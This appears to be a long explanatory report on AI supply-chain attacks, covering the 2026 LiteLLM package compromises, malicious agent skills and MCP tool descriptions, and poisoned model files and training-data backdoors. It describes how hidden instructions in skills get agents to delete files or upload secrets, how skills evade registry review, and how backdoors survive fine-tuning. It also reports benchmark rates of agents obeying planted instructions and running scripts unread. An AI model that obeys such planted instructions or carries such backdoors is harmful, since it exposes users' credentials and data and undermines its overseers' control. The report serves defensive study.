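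The malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and the container registries six minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the package was no longer available by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to that registry. The affected labels included "latest" and "main-stable", so customers who always requested the stable image could still have received the malicious one.

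The package had about 49,000 downloads in its roughly two hours on PyPI, according to Wiz's figures in Martin's report. The attack probably hit fewer users than the tens of thousands suggested in the report, because pipelines download the same package repeatedly and security companies fetch new releases to inspect them. By October 26 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release, though only five days had passed.

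The October malware had a second part, which checked every hour for new code from the attacker and ran it, so deleting LiteLLM from an infected machine didn't necessarily make the machine safe. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the version on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen.

### Why the March repairs didn't prevent October

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
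|---|---|---|
| **Way in** | A poisoned security scanner in the build pipeline | A leaked master key that LiteLLM never revoked |
| **What the attacker used to publish** | Stolen publishing credentials, outside the pipeline | LiteLLM's own pipeline, through stolen GitHub tokens |
| **Malicious versions** | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| **Time on PyPI** | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
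| **Official container images** | Unaffected | Affected for about two and a half hours |
| **First public warning** | A developer whose computer froze | A researcher at a security company |
| **Attacker** | TeamPCP | Unknown |

LiteLLM responded sensibly to the March attack. It separated the pipeline's steps, pinned the outside tools they used to fixed versions, and began to sign its container images. It also started moving to a system in which PyPI accepts releases from a particular automated job on GitHub, so there is no long-lived password to steal.

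Those repairs protected the pipeline from a bad component inside it, but in October the attacker had the powers of the pipeline's owner. When a registry is set to trust a GitHub job, anyone who controls that job can publish. LiteLLM seems to have recognised this during the incident, because it removed the registries' trusted links to its GitHub organisation to stop further releases. The signature didn't help customers either, because it correctly identified the release as coming from LiteLLM's pipeline.

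Some of the March work was also incomplete. Dholakia and Jaff had promised to reduce the number of secrets in the build system, yet in October it still held tokens that could approve a release. They had also deleted roughly 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of the code) because attackers can use a branch to run jobs, but the October attacker made new ones.

In its first statement, on October 21, LiteLLM said the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". Two days later, Jensen and Wang conceded that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the two-person rule without anyone's help. They think the attacker used separate engineers' tokens only to attract less attention. Controls that one stolen token can switch off aren't independent in any useful sense. LiteLLM has since marked parts of the first statement as inaccurate or incomplete.

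The main failures were the unrevoked key and the owner's token. Revoking the key in May would have closed this route, and a token with limited permissions would have given the attacker far less access. By LiteLLM's own reasoning, the relaxed approval rule wasn't decisive, though it has attracted attention because of its unlucky timing.

The attackers got in through a new system. LiteLLM opened its agent platform for public preview on May 8, more than six weeks after the March attack. A company can fix everything its last investigation found and still create a new risk by connecting another system to the same accounts. AI agents make this more likely, because during an experiment it's quicker to give them a person's token than to set up a limited account.

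Outside audits wouldn't have warned a customer either. On September 8, while the leaked key was still valid, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a past period. Such an audit samples controls rather than searching for live keys, so the valid key doesn't mean the auditor was careless, but it does limit what a buyer can conclude from the report.

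In November, LiteLLM also stopped signing releases with a stored key, which leaves attackers one less thing to steal, although the October attacker did not need to steal it. Trail of Bits, a security firm, has finished reviewing LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM is releasing the resulting fixes over several weeks.

### Did the March attack really reach 2,500 companies?

For months, people outside the attackers' circle had little idea how many organisations the March versions had affected. On August 11, CloudSEK, a company that tracks cyber threats, estimated that they had affected more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that CloudSEK reconstructed these numbers from stolen data the attackers had left in public. Reports named NVIDIA, Samsung, FedEx and the London Stock Exchange Group among the organisations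 in the data.

A company's presence in the data is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke into the company's systems. The malware may have copied a key that had already expired, or one that the company replaced the next morning. A file that mentions a company may also have come from a contractor's computer. The evidence supports little more than the statement by Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, that the releases "may have exposed" credentials.

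The figure of 434,000 pipelines is harder to believe. LiteLLM averages about 88,000 downloads every 40 minutes across all its versions. Even if every one of those downloads had been malicious and had gone to a different pipeline, they would account for only a fifth of the figure. The October release was up for more than twice as long and had about 49,000 downloads.

The 434,000 figure may be a mistake in retelling, since some reports of CloudSEK's work give it as a number of files, and one pipeline can easily produce several. Companies also keep their own copies of packages, and a copy made during those 40 minutes could have kept infecting machines without adding to PyPI's count.

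The stolen data may also have come from more than one attack. Snyk found that the poisoned Trivy used the same credential-stealing code as the poisoned LiteLLM versions and sent the stolen credentials through the same infrastructure. Trivy runs mostly in build pipelines and had been poisoned for days by then. If CloudSEK couldn't fully separate the two sets of victims, some of the pipelines it counted may never have installed LiteLLM.

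The length of the attack is uncertain too. LiteLLM counts 40 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the packages, but other reports give longer periods. LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. PyPI had deleted the versions by 16:00. The average rate would give about 700,000 downloads over those five hours and 21 minutes. It would then be arithmetically possible to reach 434,000 pipelines, but only if well over half of all downloads had been malicious and each malicious download had gone to a different pipeline.

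The figure of 2,500 organisations is plausible by the same test. It implies about 35 downloads per organisation within the 40 minutes, which is unremarkable for companies with many pipelines. The true number could be higher, since CloudSEK could count only what the attackers had left behind. It is therefore fair to say that thousands of companies were exposed in March, but the number that suffered any further harm remains unknown.

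When many pipelines install a poisoned package, some of them belong to people who publish packages of their own. Attackers can use credentials stolen from those pipelines to poison another package, as happened when the Trivy compromise spread to LiteLLM.

### Other packages, and the arrests

LiteLLM is the best-documented case, but attackers targeted other AI software in the same period. In May they published malicious versions of packages from TanStack and Mistral, and in June they compromised Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. Calder's fictional vendor depended on a framework of that kind. The vendor's developers would have known they were using the framework, but not that they were using LiteLLM.

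Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, Martin reports. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker. The malware in both attacks ran as soon as Python started, which might suggest a connection. But researchers had described that technique in detail in March, so anyone could have copied it.

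## What can a malicious plugin or agent skill do?

A malicious add-on can do almost anything the agent using it can do. Calder's assistant can read mail, open customer records and send messages, so whoever wrote its skill for answering complaints may be able to do all of that too. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, attributes this to the lack of isolation between a skill and the agent. Installing a malicious skill gives its author control of the agent's identity, and any harmful actions then go through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

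A malicious skill can carry malware, like a poisoned package. Unlike a package, it can also do harm without malware, because agents will often follow harmful instructions written in plain English.

### From search result to running program

A skill is a folder. Its main file, SKILL.md, has a name and a short description at the top and longer instructions below, and the folder may also contain scripts. The author gains influence over the agent in four steps:

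1. Someone at Calder, or the agent itself, searches a registry for a skill. The author has no access to anything of Calder's yet, but the wording of the skill already affects where it ranks.
2. Calder installs the skill. Its name and description go into the agent's standing instructions, and the agent uses them to decide when the skill is relevant. The author now has a sentence or two in front of the model in every session, including those that never use the skill.
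3. The agent picks the skill for a task and reads the rest of SKILL.md. The author's text can now direct the agent's other tools, such as its access to mail.
4. The agent runs the skill's scripts, usually on the user's own computer and with the user's privileges. The author's code can then read the user's files and send them elsewhere.

An MCP server advertises a list of tools, and an attacker can hide instructions in the tools' descriptions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that the model reads those descriptions as trusted context. A server that runs on Calder's own computers can access much the same things as a skill's script. If the server is remote, running on its owner's machines, its code can't open Calder's files directly, so an attacker has to get them through the agent. The owner of a remote server can also change a description after Calder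 has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull.

Users typically approve a skill once, as a whole. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they approved and what the skill does. They cite a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato CTRL researchers built a skill that was presented as a GIF maker but silently downloaded ransomware. After the first approval, the skill needed no further permission to download the ransomware or change the user's files.

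### Malicious code and malicious instructions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a calculator skill whose script let an attacker control the user's computer remotely. A good code scanner has a fair chance of catching this, because the script's connection to the attacker's server appears in the code and a calculator doesn't need one.

Instructions in ordinary language are harder to check. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case built around a skill for making presentations. The skill's design advice includes a guideline to back up every edited file to an outside server. The agent can already upload files, so the attacker doesn't need malware. The same guideline would be sensible if the company owned the server. Nobody can tell from the skill file alone whether the guideline is malicious, because that depends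 on who owns the server and what the company allows.

Code scanners look for known patterns, such as code that reads a password file and then opens a network connection. An instruction to do the same thing written in ordinary language contains no such pattern, and an attacker can reword it in many ways. In a preliminary comparison, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that two standard code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, caught almost none of the threats in skills' instructions.

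The usual defences against prompt injection don't fit malicious skills well. Most of them try to stop a model from obeying text that should only be data, such as a job applicant's CV. But an agent is supposed to obey the instructions in a skill, so a defence has to separate malicious instructions from legitimate ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 84.2% of the flaws in confirmed malicious skills were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in code files. SKILL.md can contain commands for the agent to run as well as text meant to persuade it, so the 84.2% doesn't measure how many attacks rely on persuasion. The researchers classified 33.1% of the flaws as instructions that manipulate the agent. The most common single technique was the old one of downloading and running outside code.

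### How often do agents obey?

Schmotz and colleagues released their benchmark, Skill-Inject, in February 2026. It hides a harmful instruction in one of 23 otherwise legitimate skills, gives an agent an ordinary task that calls for the skill, and checks whether the agent follows the hidden instruction. The benchmark has 202 combinations of instruction and task. In 76, the instruction is one no agent should follow, such as to delete the whole file system. The other 126 use instructions like the backup guideline, which are harmful in some companies and fine in others.

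The researchers tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each in its maker's own coding agent. They published these results for the plainly harmful instructions:

| Model | Obeyed in a single attempt | Obeyed at least once with the instruction in five different places |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 18.3% | 38.9% |
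| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini** | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because they cover different sets of instructions and different models judged the results. Still, moving the instruction to another line of the file clearly helped the attack succeed against most models, while changing the user's task made little difference. That suits an attacker, who controls the file but can't know what Calder's staff will ask for.

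Bigger models weren't reliably safer. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best. GPT-5.2 resisted far better than its programming-tuned version. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the early 2026 rates may be too high or too low for an agent Calder would use today.

When agents received the ambiguous instructions and no company rule, attack success rates ranged from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. The study's best-known figure, an attack success rate of "up to 80%", probably comes from these tests. The result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that backs up a file when nobody has forbidden it may be doing its job.

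Across three models, agents carried out the ambiguous instructions 46.8% of the time with no company rule and 26.1% of the time when their standing instructions forbade the action. Most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker could also write one sentence of the skill's description, which the model receives at the start of the session alongside the company's own rules. The rate under the rule then rose to 43.7%.

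Hiding the harmful part in a script also worked better than writing it in plain text. With ambiguous instructions, scripts succeeded 71.8% of the time and plain text 53.8%. With clearly harmful instructions, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The model often ran the script without reading it.

### Getting found, chosen and approved

Skill-Inject starts with the malicious skill already installed. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, May 2026) studies how such a skill might get installed. The researchers took 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and changed only the text of each SKILL.md file. They tested discovery, selection and vetting separately.

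The researchers used a program to find about 20 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) that would raise a skill's position in search results. Many registries convert both the query and the skill's text into lists of numbers and rank skills by how similar the lists are. With OpenAI's model for this conversion, the altered skill outscored the original 86% of the time and reached the top ten 80% of the time. Each ranking had only about 20 skills, so a skill placed at random would make the top ten about half the time. The top-three results are much stronger evidence that the method works, because altered skills ranked that high in 56% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance.

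The attack depended on knowing how the registry ranks skills. Text the researchers tuned on a different conversion model, without access to its internals, put skills in the top three only 14% to 18% of the time, about as often as chance. ClawHub's ranking formula also counts downloads. When Saha and colleagues imitated that formula, an altered skill with an average number of downloads beat the original 74% of the time. A new skill with no downloads won 94% of its comparisons at launch but 40% an hour later.

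In the selection test, an agent chose between two skills that did the same thing. One skill's description had an extra sentence that, for instance, exaggerated its abilities or claimed it was trustworthy. Four models chose that skill in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if the sentence had no effect. Calder's agent would probably treat an author's praise of a skill as information about the skill.

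To test vetting, the researchers built their own copy of a ClawHub-style check that combines fixed rules, a language model that reviews the skill, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. The check rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and the registry blocks only the malicious ones. The researchers then created 94 versions of 47 clean skills by adding harmful instructions. The check rated none of them clean, but it rated about 32% only suspicious, so those would have stayed available with a warning.

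Disguises helped harmful skills get past review, some much more than others. Trying to talk the reviewing model out of its verdict left 36.5% of the skills unblocked, barely more than with no disguise. Presenting the harmful steps as a checklist raised this to 66.3%, and rewording them in bland business language raised it to 73.9%. When the researchers put the instructions beyond the point where the reviewer stopped reading a long file, none of the skills were blocked and 87.1% were rated clean. A registry can fix that last problem by reviewing the whole file, but there is no similarly easy fix for bland wording.

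Blocking every suspicious skill would also block some popular ones. Of the 100 popular skills in the study, only 47 were in English and passed all three checks cleanly. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among existing scanners. One caught 98.4% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones, while another caught just 8.7% of malicious skills.

Multiplying the three results would not give a reliable overall success rate, because no skill in the study went through all three stages, and text that raises a skill's search ranking might also make a scanner more likely to flag it.

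### ClawHavoc

In January 2026, an attacker used a simpler method on ClawHub, a registry of agent skills. Oren Yomtov of Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then listed, with help from an OpenClaw assistant, and found 341 malicious ones. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Koi named this campaign ClawHavoc.

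The skills had believable names, suggesting tools such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser, but their supposed prerequisite was the malware. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted cryptocurrency wallets, passwords and API keys. It dates the first 28 skills to January 27–29 and a second wave to early February. For a company like Calder, the API keys may matter most, because one employee's infected laptop could expose accounts that the whole company uses.

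ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting bad skills. The button helps only after somebody notices a problem, and by then others may have installed the skill. Publishing was also nearly unrestricted. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could upload skills.

Bhardwaj reports that Koi's count had grown to 824 malicious skills by mid-February, when the registry had more than 10,700 skills, and that the security firm Antiy counted 1,184 in the registry's historical records. VPNCentral links Antiy's packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. These are counts of skills, not victims. The later counts cover a longer period and a bigger registry, so they don't contradict Koi's 341.

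ClawHub has since added its own moderation system and VirusTotal scans, but *MalSkills* (2026), a study from March, found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills across ClawHub and two other registries that advertised security checks.

### How common are bad skills?

Three figures come up again and again: 26.1%, 13.4% and 157. They come from different studies and measure different things.

The 26.1% comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from two registries in December 2025. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they analysed 31,132 and found at least one vulnerability in 8,126. They used "vulnerability" broadly, to include deliberate malice, careless programming (such as failing to pin a dependency) and practices that could be dangerous (such as overly broad access to files). They estimated the true share at between 23% and 30%. A smaller group, 5.2%,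 had features that strongly suggested malice, although the researchers didn't confirm intent in each case.

The 13.4% comes from Snyk (2026), an audit published on February 5. The audit found at least one critical issue in 534 of 3,984 skills and some kind of flaw in 1,467, according to AI Productivity's summary. Snyk's headline refers to "1467 malicious payloads", which is wrong or at least badly misleading, because manual review confirmed only 76 malicious ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report with the same count, explains that the 76 include copies of the same skill under different names, and that the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

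Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 157 skills were malicious. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, picked out 4,287 that looked suspicious, and ran those in isolated test environments baited with fake credentials. Two researchers then reviewed every skill that misbehaved. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
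|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |
| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious skills | 1.9% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious skills | 0.16% |

The 0.16% figure is certainly too low. Each test run lasted only 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act would have been missed. The researchers checked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which suggests about 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of those checked contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the test. If many of those were malicious, the true total would be far higher than 157, but the study doesn't establish that they were.

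Most of the gap between 0.16% and 11.9% probably comes from where and when the researchers looked. Koi examined one open marketplace in the middle of a campaign, while Liu, Chen and colleagues studied two large indexes of skills on GitHub. A single attacker can also change the result, as one was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. Calder's risk therefore depends much more on which registry its staff use, and when, than on any average rate.

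Later papers often mix these figures up. Bhardwaj says the 26.1% is based on 42,447 skills, but that is the number collected, not the number analysed. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, credits both the 26.1% and the 157 to one "formal analysis" of "MCP skill registries", although both come from studies of agent skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on MCP servers, which found that 7.2% were vulnerable and 5.5% had poisoned tools.

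Most confirmed malicious skills carry out fairly ordinary attacks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted 82 skills with hidden payloads by main goal and found mostly credential theft and malicious installers, with installers accounting for 34. Many attackers haven't yet needed subtler instructions, but they may turn to them once registries get better at catching malware.

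### What a formal proof can promise

A clean scan does not prove that nothing malicious is present. In March 2026, Bhardwaj proposed a formal model that provides a stronger but narrower assurance, and a tool called SkillFortify that implements part of the model.

The model lists eight resources that a skill might use, such as files, the network and the command line. For each one, a skill has one of four levels of access, in rising order: none, read, write and admin. The author declares the levels that the skill needs. SkillFortify then works out from the skill's contents what it would actually use. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a command implies write access to the command line. The skill passes if, for every resource r:

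access inferred for r ≤ access declared for r

Suppose the declared access for Calder's complaints skill is "read" for files and the network, and "none" for everything else. If the skill also contains a command, the analysis infers "write" access to the command line, which exceeds the declared "none", so the skill fails. Bhardwaj proves that if a skill passes, no operation the analysis covers can exceed the declared access.

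The model also includes an attacker who can intercept, replace or forge skills and tamper with registries, but can't forge a digital signature without the key. Bhardwaj proves that this attacker is as powerful as any other the model allows, so a defence that stops this attacker also stops the others. The proof assumes a perfect sandbox, a closed environment that a skill can't escape without permission. SkillFortify doesn't include one. It checks skills before they run, and its run-time enforcement has been designed but not built.

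The main guarantee covers only what the tool can extract from the skill's files. It does not cover commands that the skill assembles while running or instructions that manipulate the model through ordinary language. Skill-Inject's plain-text attacks are therefore largely outside the proof.

SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills in Bhardwaj's own benchmark and wrongly flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. But Bhardwaj generated the harmless skills for the benchmark, and acknowledges that real ones would be a harder test because they often run programs and use the network for legitimate reasons. The 20 misses included all eight cases in which a public skill took the name of a company's private one, because analyzing a skill's contents can't reveal that its name belongs to someone else.

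Better analysis also wouldn't solve the problem that a skill's legitimate job can require the same access as theft. A skill for answering complaints has a good reason to read customers' messages and send text over the network, so its author can honestly declare both and then use that access to steal the messages.

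## Can an attack arrive inside training data or a model file?

An attack can arrive in training data or in a model file. A model file can run an attacker's program when someone opens it, much as a poisoned package does. A model can also have a backdoor in its learned behaviour, in which case the file contains no malicious program for a scanner to find. Malicious model files have turned up on public sites, but the evidence for backdoors in learned behaviour comes from laboratories rather than from models in commercial use.

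### From collected data to a downloaded model

The vendor of Calder's assistant probably didn't train a model from nothing. It may have downloaded an open model, one that its developer publishes for others to use, and adapted it to answering complaints. Bigger companies do this too. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on another developer's Kimi K2.5, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. An outsider can interfere at several points along the way:

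1. The model's developer collects text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can edit a web page may get text into the collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common public training set.
2. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in this collection. The outsider has no access to the developer's machines at this stage, so any effect has to come from the altered pages.
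3. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a useful assistant with example answers, and often with rewards for good results. Outside contractors write many of the examples. A dishonest contractor, or an intruder in the contractor's systems, could change some of them.
4. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, on a model hub such as Hugging Face. An attacker can upload a model there too or, with a stolen login, replace someone else's.
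5. The vendor downloads the file, opens it and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Malicious code in the file runs when the vendor opens it. If the vendor bought its examples, they may contain poison as well.

A developer's digital signature can confirm that nobody changed the file after publication, but it can't reveal poison that went in during training.

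### Files that run code when opened

Many older model files use Pickle, a Python file format. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, such as "fetch this function" and "call it with these values", which the loading program carries out in order. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which the file fetches the function that runs operating-system commands and calls it with a command the attacker chose. The command runs while the model is still loading.

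Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, so the file contains no code for the loading program to run. They don't protect against a backdoor in the model's behaviour, because the backdoor is in the weights, which these formats store unchanged.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors often keep the Pickle file to support older software, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

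The two main defences are restricted loaders and scanners. A restricted loader carries out only approved operations, so it can block harmless models that need unusual ones. One such loader failed to open 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner inspects the file before anyone opens it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. People who get that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

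Scanners also miss some malicious files, because an attacker can package a file so that the loading program finds the Pickle instructions but the scanner doesn't. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that follows the same steps as the loading program without carrying out the risky ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in their own benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

### The 250-document experiment

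Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the percentage of training text an attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described here. The number would grow as developers trained on more text, so large models seemed fairly safe.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data hardly matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), giving the bigger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and variations in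 the amount of text.

Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

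The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared and to refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and it is of little use to an attacker who wants to steal data. The team put the documents straight into the training set, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to get 250 documents past a developer's filters. They also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, tested separately, that switched the model from English to German.

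Later work has filled part of that gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in pretraining that made an agent produce the attacker's output. The backdoor survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, so nobody has yet shown that 250 documents are enough for this kind of attack.

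### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones rather than dilute it.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these examples, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, made for other users without the German instruction, the newly trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

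With no clean examples, the rate reached 4% at most, even with twenty times as many poisoned ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the examples.

The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear what the German goes with. Every one of them has both the number task and the name Michael, and the model mostly links the hidden trait to the task. The clean examples have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

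L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. The constants aren't measurements, so the fit with the real 72% is partly luck, but the formula reproduces the general pattern.

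The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned a model on answers that cheated on a grading test, each paired with an instruction that openly asked for cheating. Some developers add such instructions hoping that the model will then cheat only when told to. After fine-tuning on the cheating answers alone, the model gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the data was cheating answers and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, it stayed at about 4.5%.

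The experiments used small models and covered only fine-tuning, not pretraining. Still, a vendor might test a purchased dataset by training a model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing the data with clean examples of its own. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates or tags that identify a source before combining data from several suppliers, but they haven't tested this. Inspecting the examples may not be enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

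### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

If Calder's vendor trains a downloaded model on its own clean examples, the latest experiments suggest that this will usually weaken a backdoor but not reliably remove it.

Zhan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with agents that fix software. When an agent read code containing a particular comment, their backdoor made it issue a command to upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The researchers then played the part of an innocent developer. They fine-tuned the model on clean examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks.

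Before this training, the backdoor worked every time. The researchers also made a strengthened version, which an attacker could prepare before release without seeing the developer's data. The table gives the success rates afterwards:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
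|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 billion parameters** | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| **7 billion parameters** | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| **30 billion parameters** | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening happened during fine-tuning. The changes of one or two points during reinforcement learning are too small to be meaningful, because each figure comes from 100 trials.

An attacker with an 8% success rate can raise the odds of a theft by leaving the trigger in many places. If each encounter independently had an 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in twenty encounters would be about 81%.

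Ordinary performance tests might or might not raise suspicion. At 7 billion parameters, the models with the ordinary and the strengthened backdoors both ended up solving 9% of a standard set of programming tasks. At 30 billion, the original clean model solved 33.7%, while the backdoored versions solved about 5% to 7% both before and after the developer's training. A vendor that compared the download's score with the original's published score would have noticed that something was badly wrong, so a real attacker would need to preserve more of the model's performance.

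Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether further training removes a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), inputs of a certain length triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its private instructions. After fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model sorted news almost as accurately as a clean one. But in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The clean data taught the model to be harmless, which directly opposed the hidden behaviour. A vendor teaching its assistant to answer complaints wouldn't normally include examples that oppose a backdoor it doesn't know about.

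*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026) reports that further training with harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that had been almost completely inactive. A vendor that tests a model when it arrives should therefore test it again after any further training. Even then, a test is unlikely to find a backdoor unless the test happens to include the trigger.

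### What has turned up outside the laboratory

Researchers have found malicious model files on public hubs, but nobody has a good count. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports of over 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. It also cites reports of more in February 2025 that used broken Pickle files to avoid detection. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models by April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), so the known malicious models are a tiny share. Someone looking for a well-known model is unlikely to download one of them by accident.

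The more recent survey by Qin and colleagues found even less among popular models. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the Pickle files they identified. It rated 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues appear to have judged all 21 false alarms, because they count them as harmless when comparing scanners. Their survey covered only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so it would have missed a malicious file that an attacker had just uploaded or sent to a particular victim.

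There is much less real-world evidence of models with poisoned behaviour. In the experiments above, researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, mostly in small models. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and describes backdoors as a growing area of research, but the real incidents in that review concern agents' tools and the software around them. None of this work documents an outsider successfully poisoning a commercial model through its training data.

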